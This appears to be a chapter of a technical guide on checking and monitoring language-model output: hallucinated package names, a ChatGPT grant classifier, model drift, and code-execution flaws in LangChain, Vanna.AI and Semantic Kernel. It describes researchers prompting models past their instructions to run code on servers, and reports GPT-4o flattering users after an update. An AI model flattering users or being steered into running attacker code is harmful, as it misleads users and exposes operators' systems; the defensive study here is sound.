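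Security researchers showed that people would install a package published under a name that models had invented, before criminals were known to use the technique. Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, noticed that the name huggingface-cli kept coming up, and published a harmless package under it. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba's installation instructions for one of its projects included the name, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

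In a more recent case involving agents, Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories referred to react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name was apparently a blend of two real tools. Eriksen traced every reference to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 AI-generated *skill files*, which tell agents how to do a task. Other people had copied the files without checking whether the package existed. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package. An unused name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners on its first day and then none, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who is downloading.

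Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often AI models invent package names. He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. Spracklen and colleagues had put the same questions to 2024 models and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model in the newer group, did no worse than the commercial models in that group.

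All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several companies. Such registrations have been rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the others, although the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

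In all these cases, the program did not look up the package before installing it. It has to compare the name with a list of approved packages or check who published the package. Checking only that the name exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it.

### Yes or no for 1,162 grants

Court exhibits from a lawsuit over US research funding show in unusual detail how officials used a model's answers. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, reviewed grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded. According to the exhibits, published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, DOGE team member Justin Fox submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. The prompt was "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.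 The reply had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and stay under 120 characters.

This is a classifier with two labels, and its answers fit into a spreadsheet. The High Point Museum in North Carolina lost a $349,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. Fortune (2026) reports that the classifier had answered "Yes" for this grant, explaining that better systems improve the conditions for preserving the collections.

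The prompt didn't define DEI, and the words "at all" encourage a yes for even the remotest connection. A reviewer could have tested the prompt in an afternoon by running it on a few dozen grants that people had already sorted. It is unclear how many grants the answers decided, because Fox also used a keyword list and ratings by the agency's staff.

McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, counts more than 1,400 terminated grants worth over $100 million. She criticized the use of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). But she blocked the terminations because they were unconstitutional and DOGE had no authority to direct them, and more accurate answers would not have fixed either problem.

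A second case rests on weaker evidence. Two unnamed officials told NBC News that an AI tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had marked recruits as having police experience if their résumés contained the word "officer", even if they had been compliance officers. The agency therefore sent some recruits to a shorter training course. It reportedly found the mistake, read the résumés by hand and assigned the recruits further training. Checking a sample of the tool's labels against actual work histories would have exposed the error before the agency used the labels to assign training.

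### Checking a reply against records

A *domain validator* compares a reply with the facts and rules of the business. For the refund program it might look like this:

```
 1  function find_problem(result, email):
 2      order = orders.find(result.order_number)
 3      if order is missing:
 4          return "no such order"
 5      if order.customer != email.sender:
 6          return "order belongs to someone else"
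 7      if result.refund_amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
 8          return "more than the customer is owed"
 9      return nothing
10
11  result = read_email(email.text)
12  if result is nothing: skip this email
13  problem = find_problem(result, email)
14  if problem: send_to_person(email, result, problem)
15  else: pay(result.order_number, result.refund_amount)
```

Line 12 skips the email because `read_email` has already passed it to a person. Line 7 subtracts earlier refunds, so a repeated email cannot trigger a second full refund. Every check uses a record the model did not write.

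The validator limits the damage but does not ensure that the amount is right. If a customer paid $40 for a set of mugs and wants $12 back for a broken one, a reply of 40 passes every check. The programmer could also require the amount to appear in the email or to match the price of an item in the order. This would catch the error but would also block requests from customers who name no figure.

Li recommends checking orders against the menu and the safety rules but did not measure the effect of doing so. The results allow a rough estimate. With the schema enforced, the four models together wrongly accepted 193 orders. Of these, 111 were for a dish or an extra that the restaurant didn't offer. A menu lookup would stop them unless the model had replaced the unavailable item with one on the menu. The other 82 involved an allergy or a diet. Catching those requires a record of the customer's restriction,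 which in OrderBench comes from a field that the model fills in. If the model leaves out a dairy allergy, the check will accept cheese sauce. An ordering page could avoid this problem by having customers enter their allergies in a separate box.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained decoding to stop models from inventing package names. When a model begins an installation command, the software allows only tokens that can still lead to a name in a catalogue of all 706,618 names on PyPI. The share of invented names, which had ranged from 3.3% to 8.4% across five small models, fell to zero. Replies took 7% to 28% longer, and the models' scores on a standard programming test did not change.

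The alternatives were less effective. Adding real package names to the prompt cut the share of invented names from 8.4% to 5.8% for one model but slightly raised it for another. Asking the model to check its own answer lowered the share for all five models, to between 2.0% and 7.6%. Additional training lowered one model's share from 16.1% to 2.7% on a different set of questions, but the model's score on the programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

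The guarantee covers only whether the name is on the list. A model that would have written an invented name now has to write a real one, which may be the wrong package. If the list is a copy of the public registry, it will include any malicious package that the registry hasn't yet removed. A company can avoid this by using a list of packages it has approved. It needs to run the model itself to block tokens this way, but customers of a hosted service can still check the names after the reply arrives.

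### What to do with a rejected reply

When a check fails, the program can try to repair the reply, ask again, or fail closed. Repair keeps the process moving, but it can give the user something they didn't ask for. For example, if a customer orders a burger with pineapple and the restaurant has none, code could drop the pineapple without asking. Li advises asking the customer instead, especially where safety is at stake.

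*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a small example of asking the model again and then failing closed. A coding model received ten prompts, each naming a package that did not exist. In one case the model proposed the exact name, a checker rejected it, and the program gave up after several retries without installing it. The model avoided the exact name in the other nine cases, but in three of them it chose a similar name that the checker also treated as suspicious. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often the checker would miss a nonexistent package.

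Checks that fail closed also stop good replies. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund emails and the model misreads 50 of them. A validator that stops 40 of the 50, along with 30 correct replies, leaves 70 emails for the staff and lets ten wrong refunds through. A stricter version might stop 45 wrong replies and 130 correct ones. Staff would handle 175 emails, 105 more than before, to prevent five more mistakes. That is 21 extra emails per mistake prevented, which is worth it for a $2,000 refund but hardly for a $12 one. The shop could therefore apply the stricter version only to refunds above a certain amount.

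The reviewer of a rejected reply needs the original email as well as the extracted values. Someone who sees only "25 to 35" has no reason to doubt it, and the 120-character explanation for the museum's air conditioning sounded reasonable.

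## What happens when the model behind a call changes?

The shop's pass rates and checks apply to the model it tested. If the provider changes that model, the same refund code may read the same emails differently. This is *behavioural drift*, a change in what a model call returns although the calling code has not changed. Unlike run-to-run variation, drift shifts the whole spread of replies. For example, a call that read 95% of emails correctly in May may read 88% correctly in June.

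### Names, versions and retirement dates

A *snapshot* name refers to one dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If the shop calls a snapshot, it keeps the same version until the retirement date and can choose when to move during the notice period. If it calls an alias instead, the provider can point that alias to a newer version overnight.

A model's replies may also change while its snapshot name stays the same. Replies depend on more than the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and Chauvin and colleagues list other things a provider might change. It may replace the software or chips that run the model. It may *quantize* the weights, or store them with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly alters the scores. It may send some requests to a smaller model when traffic peaks. Chauvin and colleagues raise quantization and peak-time switching only as possibilities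 and name no provider that has done either in secret.

Changes to the *system prompt*, the instructions an operator places before the user's text, are better documented. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok gave users of the social network X replies shaped by an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

### Early evidence from image labels and ChatGPT

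Programmers dealt with changing models before chatbots. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo and colleagues, 2020) examines commercial services that label images. Providers retrained the models behind these services without issuing a new version number, and programs could not request the model from a particular date.

The paper illustrates the harm with an invented engineer, Pam, who builds a fall detector for a care home. Her code looks for a "person" whose outline changes from upright to flat, and it passes uncertain cases to the staff. Three months later, the service has started to label some of the people "child", and the staff complain that they have far too many cases to check.

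Cummaudo and colleagues built software that watches for such changes and tried it on 331 images whose results had evolved. It flagged 2,461 substantial changes in the sets of labels and 1,054 in the confidence scores. Because the results for all 331 images had evolved, these counts don't show how often results change for an ordinary photo. Even small changes can break a program. A label that becomes more specific may no longer match the programmer's word list, and a score that drops from 0.72 to 0.68 falls below a cut-off of 0.7.

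In a 2022 paper, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested a range of machine-learning services and found significant shifts in a third of them, according to a summary by Chauvin and colleagues. The same three researchers then compared ChatGPT's behaviour in March and June 2023 and found that the share of GPT-4's coding replies that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%.

Given the study's design, the drop is better read as the effect of an upgrade. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe it as happening without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. An alias that moved from the March version to the June version would have exposed its callers to the drop, while a program that called the March snapshot would have avoided it for as long as that snapshot was available. The measure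 also counts only replies that run as they stand, so a model whose only change was to put code fences around correct code would score worse.

### Watching 189 endpoints with one token

Someone has to keep measuring a model to show that it has changed under a fixed name, and the usual method is expensive. DailyBench, a project that put benchmark questions to five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

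Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes, using the "x" prompt described earlier. Their program sends that one letter, asks for a single token and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return with the reply. Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so even training for an unrelated purpose tends to shift these probabilities.

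Because these probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, the test compares averages. It takes the logarithm of each probability, averages it for each token over an earlier and a later group of requests, and then averages the absolute differences across the n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |earlier average_i − later average_i|

Suppose two tokens average −0.5 and −1.5 in the earlier group and −0.7 and −1.1 in the later one. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is more than noise, the program pools all the requests and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, recalculating S each time. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as 0.3, the service has probably changed.

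The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by training it a little more, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by AUC, the chance that the method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

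| Method | AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token test | 0.915 | $0.14 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 | 1 in 2 |

The margins of error for the one-token test and the algebra questions overlap, so their overall scores don't show which is better. The one-token test is clearly cheaper and more sensitive to small changes. All three methods did poorly on LoRA, a form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

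Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real *endpoints* (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's readings with the next day's, and counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the count leaves out subtle shifts.

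| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
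| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. The company that hosts an open-weight model decides how to run it, so an endpoint's behavior can change even though the weights are public and anyone can keep a copy.

At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a team whose product uses five average endpoints should expect about four changes a year (5 × 0.86 = 4.3). At Fireworks' rate it would be 11, and at xAI's about two. OpenAI's endpoints had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is probably not luck, because the average rate would have produced about six. OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence.

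These rates are rough because the researchers watched the average endpoint for less than three months and had no list of real changes to check against. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably cosmetic, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model.

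The shop also cannot tell from a shift in the response to "x" whether the change will harm its refunds, or whether the provider changed the model or only the machines it runs on. The test also needs an endpoint that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

### Three bugs under an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, several Claude models got worse for some users, although Anthropic had not replaced the models. The company traced the decline to three infrastructure bugs, described in McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

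From August 5, 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the peak at 16%, in the worst hour on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests for the same model.

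A second bug began on August 25, on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations for the chip. The sampling software discards all but the most probable tokens before it draws one, and a fast approximate method for finding them sometimes lost the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until August 26, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

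Using a snapshot name would not have protected anyone here, because the faults were in the machines and software that served the models. Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem. One reason the company gave, quoted in Willison (2025), is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a damaged reply could still earn a good score. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints conflicted because each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

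A customer's tests would also have had trouble catching this. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, there is a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) that 100 independent test calls include no misrouted request, and a misrouted one might still pass. Sticky routing makes detection harder, because an entire test run could land on healthy servers.

Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. In a sceptical comment on the forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn noted that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its outputs. A unit test would compare them with the correct answer and fail when they differ.

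### Updates that had passed their tests

A deliberate update to GPT-4o, completed on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The model had already received five major updates under the same name since its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

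OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it launched the update because of the positive results. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether people were pleased, and flattery pleases people. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Late on the following Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

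A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

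| Change | In force | Effect | Why tests did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | It arose only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments masked it |
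| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Weeks of testing showed no loss, but a wider set of tests later did |

The changes did not affect programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API, but they could affect programs built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked from outside like a general, inconsistent decline. In early March, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

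When users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse, Tibo and the Codex Team (2025) found no single large fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, they attributed the reports to several smaller problems and to shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

### What a pinned version protects

*Pinning* a version means calling a snapshot instead of an alias. It is free and removes one cause of drift, because the provider can't substitute a newer model before the snapshot's retirement date. In the refund program, this means replacing "shop-model" on line 4 with a dated name and recording that name with every logged reply, so that investigators can later tell which model was used for each refund.

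Pinning does not protect against faulty servers or a changed system prompt in a product built on the model. Callers also have to trust the provider, because they cannot easily verify that a dated name still leads to the same model. The shop could avoid relying on a provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. It would then control every update, but it would also have to maintain the system, and moving to a different type of GPU can still change some answers, as it did in Suzuki's tests.

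Pinning a model version only postpones a change, because the provider will eventually retire that version. The shop has to use the delay to find out how the next version will affect its emails.

### Regression suites and compatibility gates

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of test cases that a team reruns after every change to catch behaviour that got worse. For a model call, the team needs to run each case several times and check properties of the output instead of looking for an exact match. It also needs to group the cases by task, because a newer model can be better on average but worse at one task that matters.

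Suppose the shop has 200 test emails. The old model handles 180 correctly and the new one handles 186, but the new model could still have introduced 10 new failures while fixing 16 old ones. Researchers call these new failures *negative flips*. If all ten are among the suite's 40 refund requests, the model change has broken the handling of a quarter of them.

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure built around this problem. The team writes down what the application needs from the model, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and sets a threshold for each group. A *compatibility gate* then blocks a new model or sends it for review if any group falls short. Applied to the shop, a gate could look like this:

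```
1  function may_adopt(candidate, current):
2      for each group in test_groups:
3          old = pass_rate(current, group.cases)
4          new = pass_rate(candidate, group.cases)
5          if new < group.minimum: return false
6          if new < old - group.allowed_drop: return false
7      return true
```

Line 5 stops a model that is too weak for the task, and line 6 stops one that is clearly worse than the model already in use.

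There is little evidence for this design so far. Chishti and colleagues tested it by hand through the website, using 25 prompts on seven Claude models with three to five runs per prompt. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but output for tasks that required JSON changed more. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but with so few runs, ordinary sampling variation could explain the failure equally well. The trial shows that grouped tests can expose differences between models, but it did not measure whether a gate prevents failures in a live product.

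Setting thresholds is the hard part, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge. Their example for a coding assistant requires 100% of JSON replies to fit the format. If a good model fits the format 99.9% of the time, a suite of 500 runs will reject it about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Small drops, on the other hand, are easy to miss. If a new model lowers the true pass rate from 95% to 92%, and each model is run 100 times, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 3.5 points, more than the drop itself. For the drop to reach twice that random error, the shop needs about 540 runs of each model. It can run that many for refunds and use a cruder test for how the program files thank-you notes.

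In regulated software, an unnoticed change can also have legal consequences. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists "instability under change" as one of six risks for products such as clinical research platforms. A new model version from the provider, an edited prompt or an updated document collection could each undermine the tests that support a product's approval, and might require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

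### A prompt change is a release

Editing a prompt can change a program's behaviour as much as switching to a new model can, though the edit may look like a correction to a sentence. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested what happens when a developer adds sensible-sounding general advice to a working prompt. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, ran on a local computer at temperature zero. Each model ran 30 cases per task on three tasks: extracting data as JSON, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. The table shows how many cases passed every check.

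| Model and task | Short prompt | General rules added to the request | Full "improved" system prompt | Advice written to avoid conflicts with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Qwen 2.5, total of 90** | 50 | 48 | 65 | 69 |
| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
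| Llama 3, answers from documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Llama 3, total of 90** | 39 | 44 | 68 | 69 |

The general rules cut Qwen's score on document questions from 26 to 9, a drop too large to attribute to chance. They also raised its extraction score from 4 to 22, so the total hardly moved. The full "improved" prompt raised the total by 15 but lowered the document score by 10. A developer who looked only at the total would have released that prompt and made the program worse at answering questions from documents.

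Llama 3's scores on document questions changed by only three cases in either direction, which may be chance, so advice that hurts one model doesn't necessarily hurt another. Extraction improved mostly because the short prompt had done poorly, often producing replies with code fences or explanations around the JSON.

Commey ran each case once, wrote both the prompts and the tests, and checked document answers only for citation marks and expected words, not for accuracy. The size of these effects may therefore not carry over to larger models, but Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is some evidence that the problem also occurs in them. The instruction that caused trouble in April 2026 asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this line had lowered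 the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to keep measuring the effect of individual lines and to release risky changes gradually. It has announced these controls but has not published measurements of what they catch. A smaller team can apply the same idea by storing prompts with the code, numbering each version, and sending every edit through the gate it uses for new models. In the code above, `candidate` would then refer to both a model and its prompt.

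### Canary prompts

A gate works only for changes that a team knows about. To detect other changes, a program can regularly send *canary prompts*, which are a few fixed requests with known good answers. The shop might send 20 old emails every hour and raise an alarm when the number of correct readings falls well below its usual level. With so few emails, this check will detect a severe drop in accuracy quickly, but a drop of a few percentage points slowly or never.

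Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their one-token test as a first alarm and running fuller tests only when it goes off. That would suit the shop if its provider returns probabilities, because hourly checks would cost almost nothing. The test's results on deliberately altered models support this use, but nobody has yet measured how often its alarms precede a real loss of quality in an application.

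The monitoring software that Cummaudo and colleagues built for image services goes further by putting the alarm in the path of every call. It is a *proxy*, a program that sits between the application and the service. The developer supplies images typical of the application and sets limits on how far their labels and scores may change. The proxy sends these images to the service at intervals and compares the results with the original ones. If the results have changed too much, the application's next call returns an error describing the problem, such as a missing label or a confidence score outside its limit. With this proxy, Pam would have learned about the "child" labels from her own software, perhaps months before the care home called.

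The developer chooses whether a violation blocks the call, adds a warning to the result or is only logged. For the refund program, the shop could block payments and have its staff handle them until someone has rerun the suite. For sorting emails by topic, where a mistake does little harm, it could let the calls continue and read the warnings the next morning.

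## What happened when programs carried out a model's output unchecked?

A bad reply in the shop's program can at worst cause a wrong refund, because the code only files emails and pays money. In other programs, the model writes a database query, some Python or a system command, and the surrounding code runs it unchecked. This is *unsafe output handling*, which means passing a model's reply to an interpreter (which runs program text directly), a database, a browser or a shell (which runs operating system commands) without checking it. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, counts "improper output handling" among the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

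An agent can also do damage without an interpreter. If it has tools that delete, send, publish or pay, it can use one at the wrong moment even when nobody is trying to trick it.

### How a prompt reaches the server

Imagine that the shop adds a web page where customers ask questions about its products in plain English:

```
1  function answer(question):
2      code = call_model("shop-model",
3          "Write Python that answers this from products.csv: " + question)
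4      return run_python(code)
```

The programmer expects a few lines of Python that search a product list, but line 4 runs whatever the model returns, with all the rights of the web server's account. That code can typically read the shop's files, including the passwords and keys the program uses, and connect to other machines. Because the customer supplies part of the prompt, and the prompt shapes the code, a customer can influence what the server runs. Security researchers call this *remote code execution*.

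Web programmers made a similar mistake decades ago when they pasted visitors' text straight into SQL queries. An attacker had to know SQL to exploit that mistake, but a request in ordinary language can be enough when a model writes the code. Such requests are also hard to screen, because many different sentences can lead a model to write the same code.

### A scan of eleven frameworks

Many programmers never write a line like line 4. They use a *framework*, a library that handles prompts and replies, and the framework runs the code several layers down. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, a tool built to find these hidden calls.

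LLMSmith starts from functions that run code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`, and traces back through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. It does not track what data travels along the path, so the researchers checked each path by hand.

LLMSmith found 51 paths in 11 frameworks in less than a minute, the longest with 12 calls. An existing tool found 13 and ran out of time on four frameworks. The researchers could use 44 of the 51 paths to run code of their choice.

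The paths led to 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one let an outsider read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received numbers in CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known software flaws, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone. The other three required an uploaded file or a direct request to the framework.

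Liu and colleagues then attacked 51 public applications that might have inherited the flaws. The source code of 24 called the vulnerable functions. The other 27 had no public code, but their descriptions suggested a similar design.

| Result | Source code public | Source code not public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Application was not working properly | 7 | 6 | 13 |
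| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Application ran the code where it could not harm the server | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown reason for failure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Of the 17 successes, 16 gave the researchers remote code execution and one let them inject SQL. They gained lasting remote control of 14 servers, including administrator access to four of them.

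The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, but the researchers picked ones likely to be vulnerable, so the result does not mean that a third of all applications built on language models were open to attack. The 34 failures do not show that most were secure either, because 23 of those applications did not work or could not run code. Among the other 28, the attacks succeeded on 17, or 61%. Only two of the 51 are known to have resisted because of where they ran the code.

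Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks needed only a plain request. In seven others, the researchers first had to get the model to disregard its instructions or safety training. In the remaining two, they had to get around restrictions on the code itself. Some frameworks were unintentionally harder to attack because they wrapped each question in a long template, where a short malicious request tended to get lost.

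The tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model might refuse some of these requests. But line 4 will still run anything the model writes.

An attack can also harm users who typed nothing unusual. On local copies of vulnerable applications, Liu and colleagues changed the running program to give other users false answers and to copy the keys those users entered for paid model services. Neither change would have been obvious to the victims.

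### LangChain's code-running components

Early versions of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, ran model-written code without checking it. Language models can make mistakes in arithmetic, so LangChain's LLMMathChain component asked the model to write Python for a calculation and then ran it. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version through 0.0.131 as affected. A second component, PALChain, had the same flaw, which GitLab lists as fixed in version 0.0.236.

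An early repair to the mathematics component replaced `exec`, which runs a whole Python program, with `eval`, which evaluates a single expression. That stopped some of the reported attacks, but an expression can still call a function that runs system commands. A calculator needs neither and could accept only digits, brackets and arithmetic signs, with a limit on the size of the result so that a short expression cannot tie up the machine.

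Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a third component, LangChain's agent for data tables, which had the model write Python and then ran it. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, used the agent in a prototype meant to let people question its ratings in plain English, for instance to find the best-rated lightweight snowblower. The organization hired a security firm, Include Security, to review the design.

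The reviewers found a known flaw, CVE-2023-39659, and official advice to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. They wondered how such a problem could have been fixed, so they read the code and found a function that appeared to make the model's output safe before running it. The function only removed spaces and the word "python" from the start of the code, and backticks from around it. Like `remove_fence` in the refund program, it made a reply readable to the next piece of software. This left harmful code ready to run without making it any safer.

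The reviewers found that developers had proposed several real repairs, including a restricted version of Python and a small isolated container, but a bot that cleans up inactive discussions had closed three of these efforts with nothing resolved. The developers eventually announced that they were retiring the risky code, but they moved it to a directory for experimental features instead. The latest version was still exploitable when the reviewers tested it.

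Moving the code helped somewhat, because a developer who has to fetch a component from a directory marked "experimental" gets a warning. But many companies check their software by comparing version numbers with a list of known flaws, and that check would have found no problem. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other designs.

### Vanna.AI's charts

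Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns questions into SQL and runs the queries. Researchers at the software company JFrog expected to find a problem with the SQL but found one in the library's charts instead, according to the company's *When Prompts Go Rogue*.

After a query, the library can draw a chart of the results. It sends the model a second prompt, which includes the user's question and the SQL, asks for Python that draws a suitable chart, and passes the reply to `exec`. A user could therefore word a question so that the generated code did something else on the server. Charts are on by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, so even developers who only wanted answers from a database were exposed.

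Vanna.AI's maintainer responded with a guide to using the library more safely, which leaves each developer to isolate the code or turn off the charts. Developers who install the library without reading the guide get the original behaviour.

Liu and colleagues found the same flaw independently, so the catalogue has two entries for it, with different scores. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) lists a severity of 8.1 and an estimated 15% chance of exploitation. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) lists a severity of 9.8 and an estimated chance below 1%. It also gives the missing isolation as the root cause and lists no fix from the vendor. A team that prioritizes repairs by score alone could treat the bug as urgent or ignore it, depending on which entry it read.

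### Semantic Kernel's hotel search

In the LangChain and Vanna.AI cases, the model was supposed to write code, but in a 2026 case it only had to supply the name of a city. Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws its security researchers found in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents, which had more than 27,000 stars on GitHub.

The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the argument "Paris". The framework then has to select the records for that city. In simplified form, it did so in the first of these two ways:

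```
unsafe:  matches = eval("record.city == '" + city + "'")
safe:    matches = (record.city == city)
```

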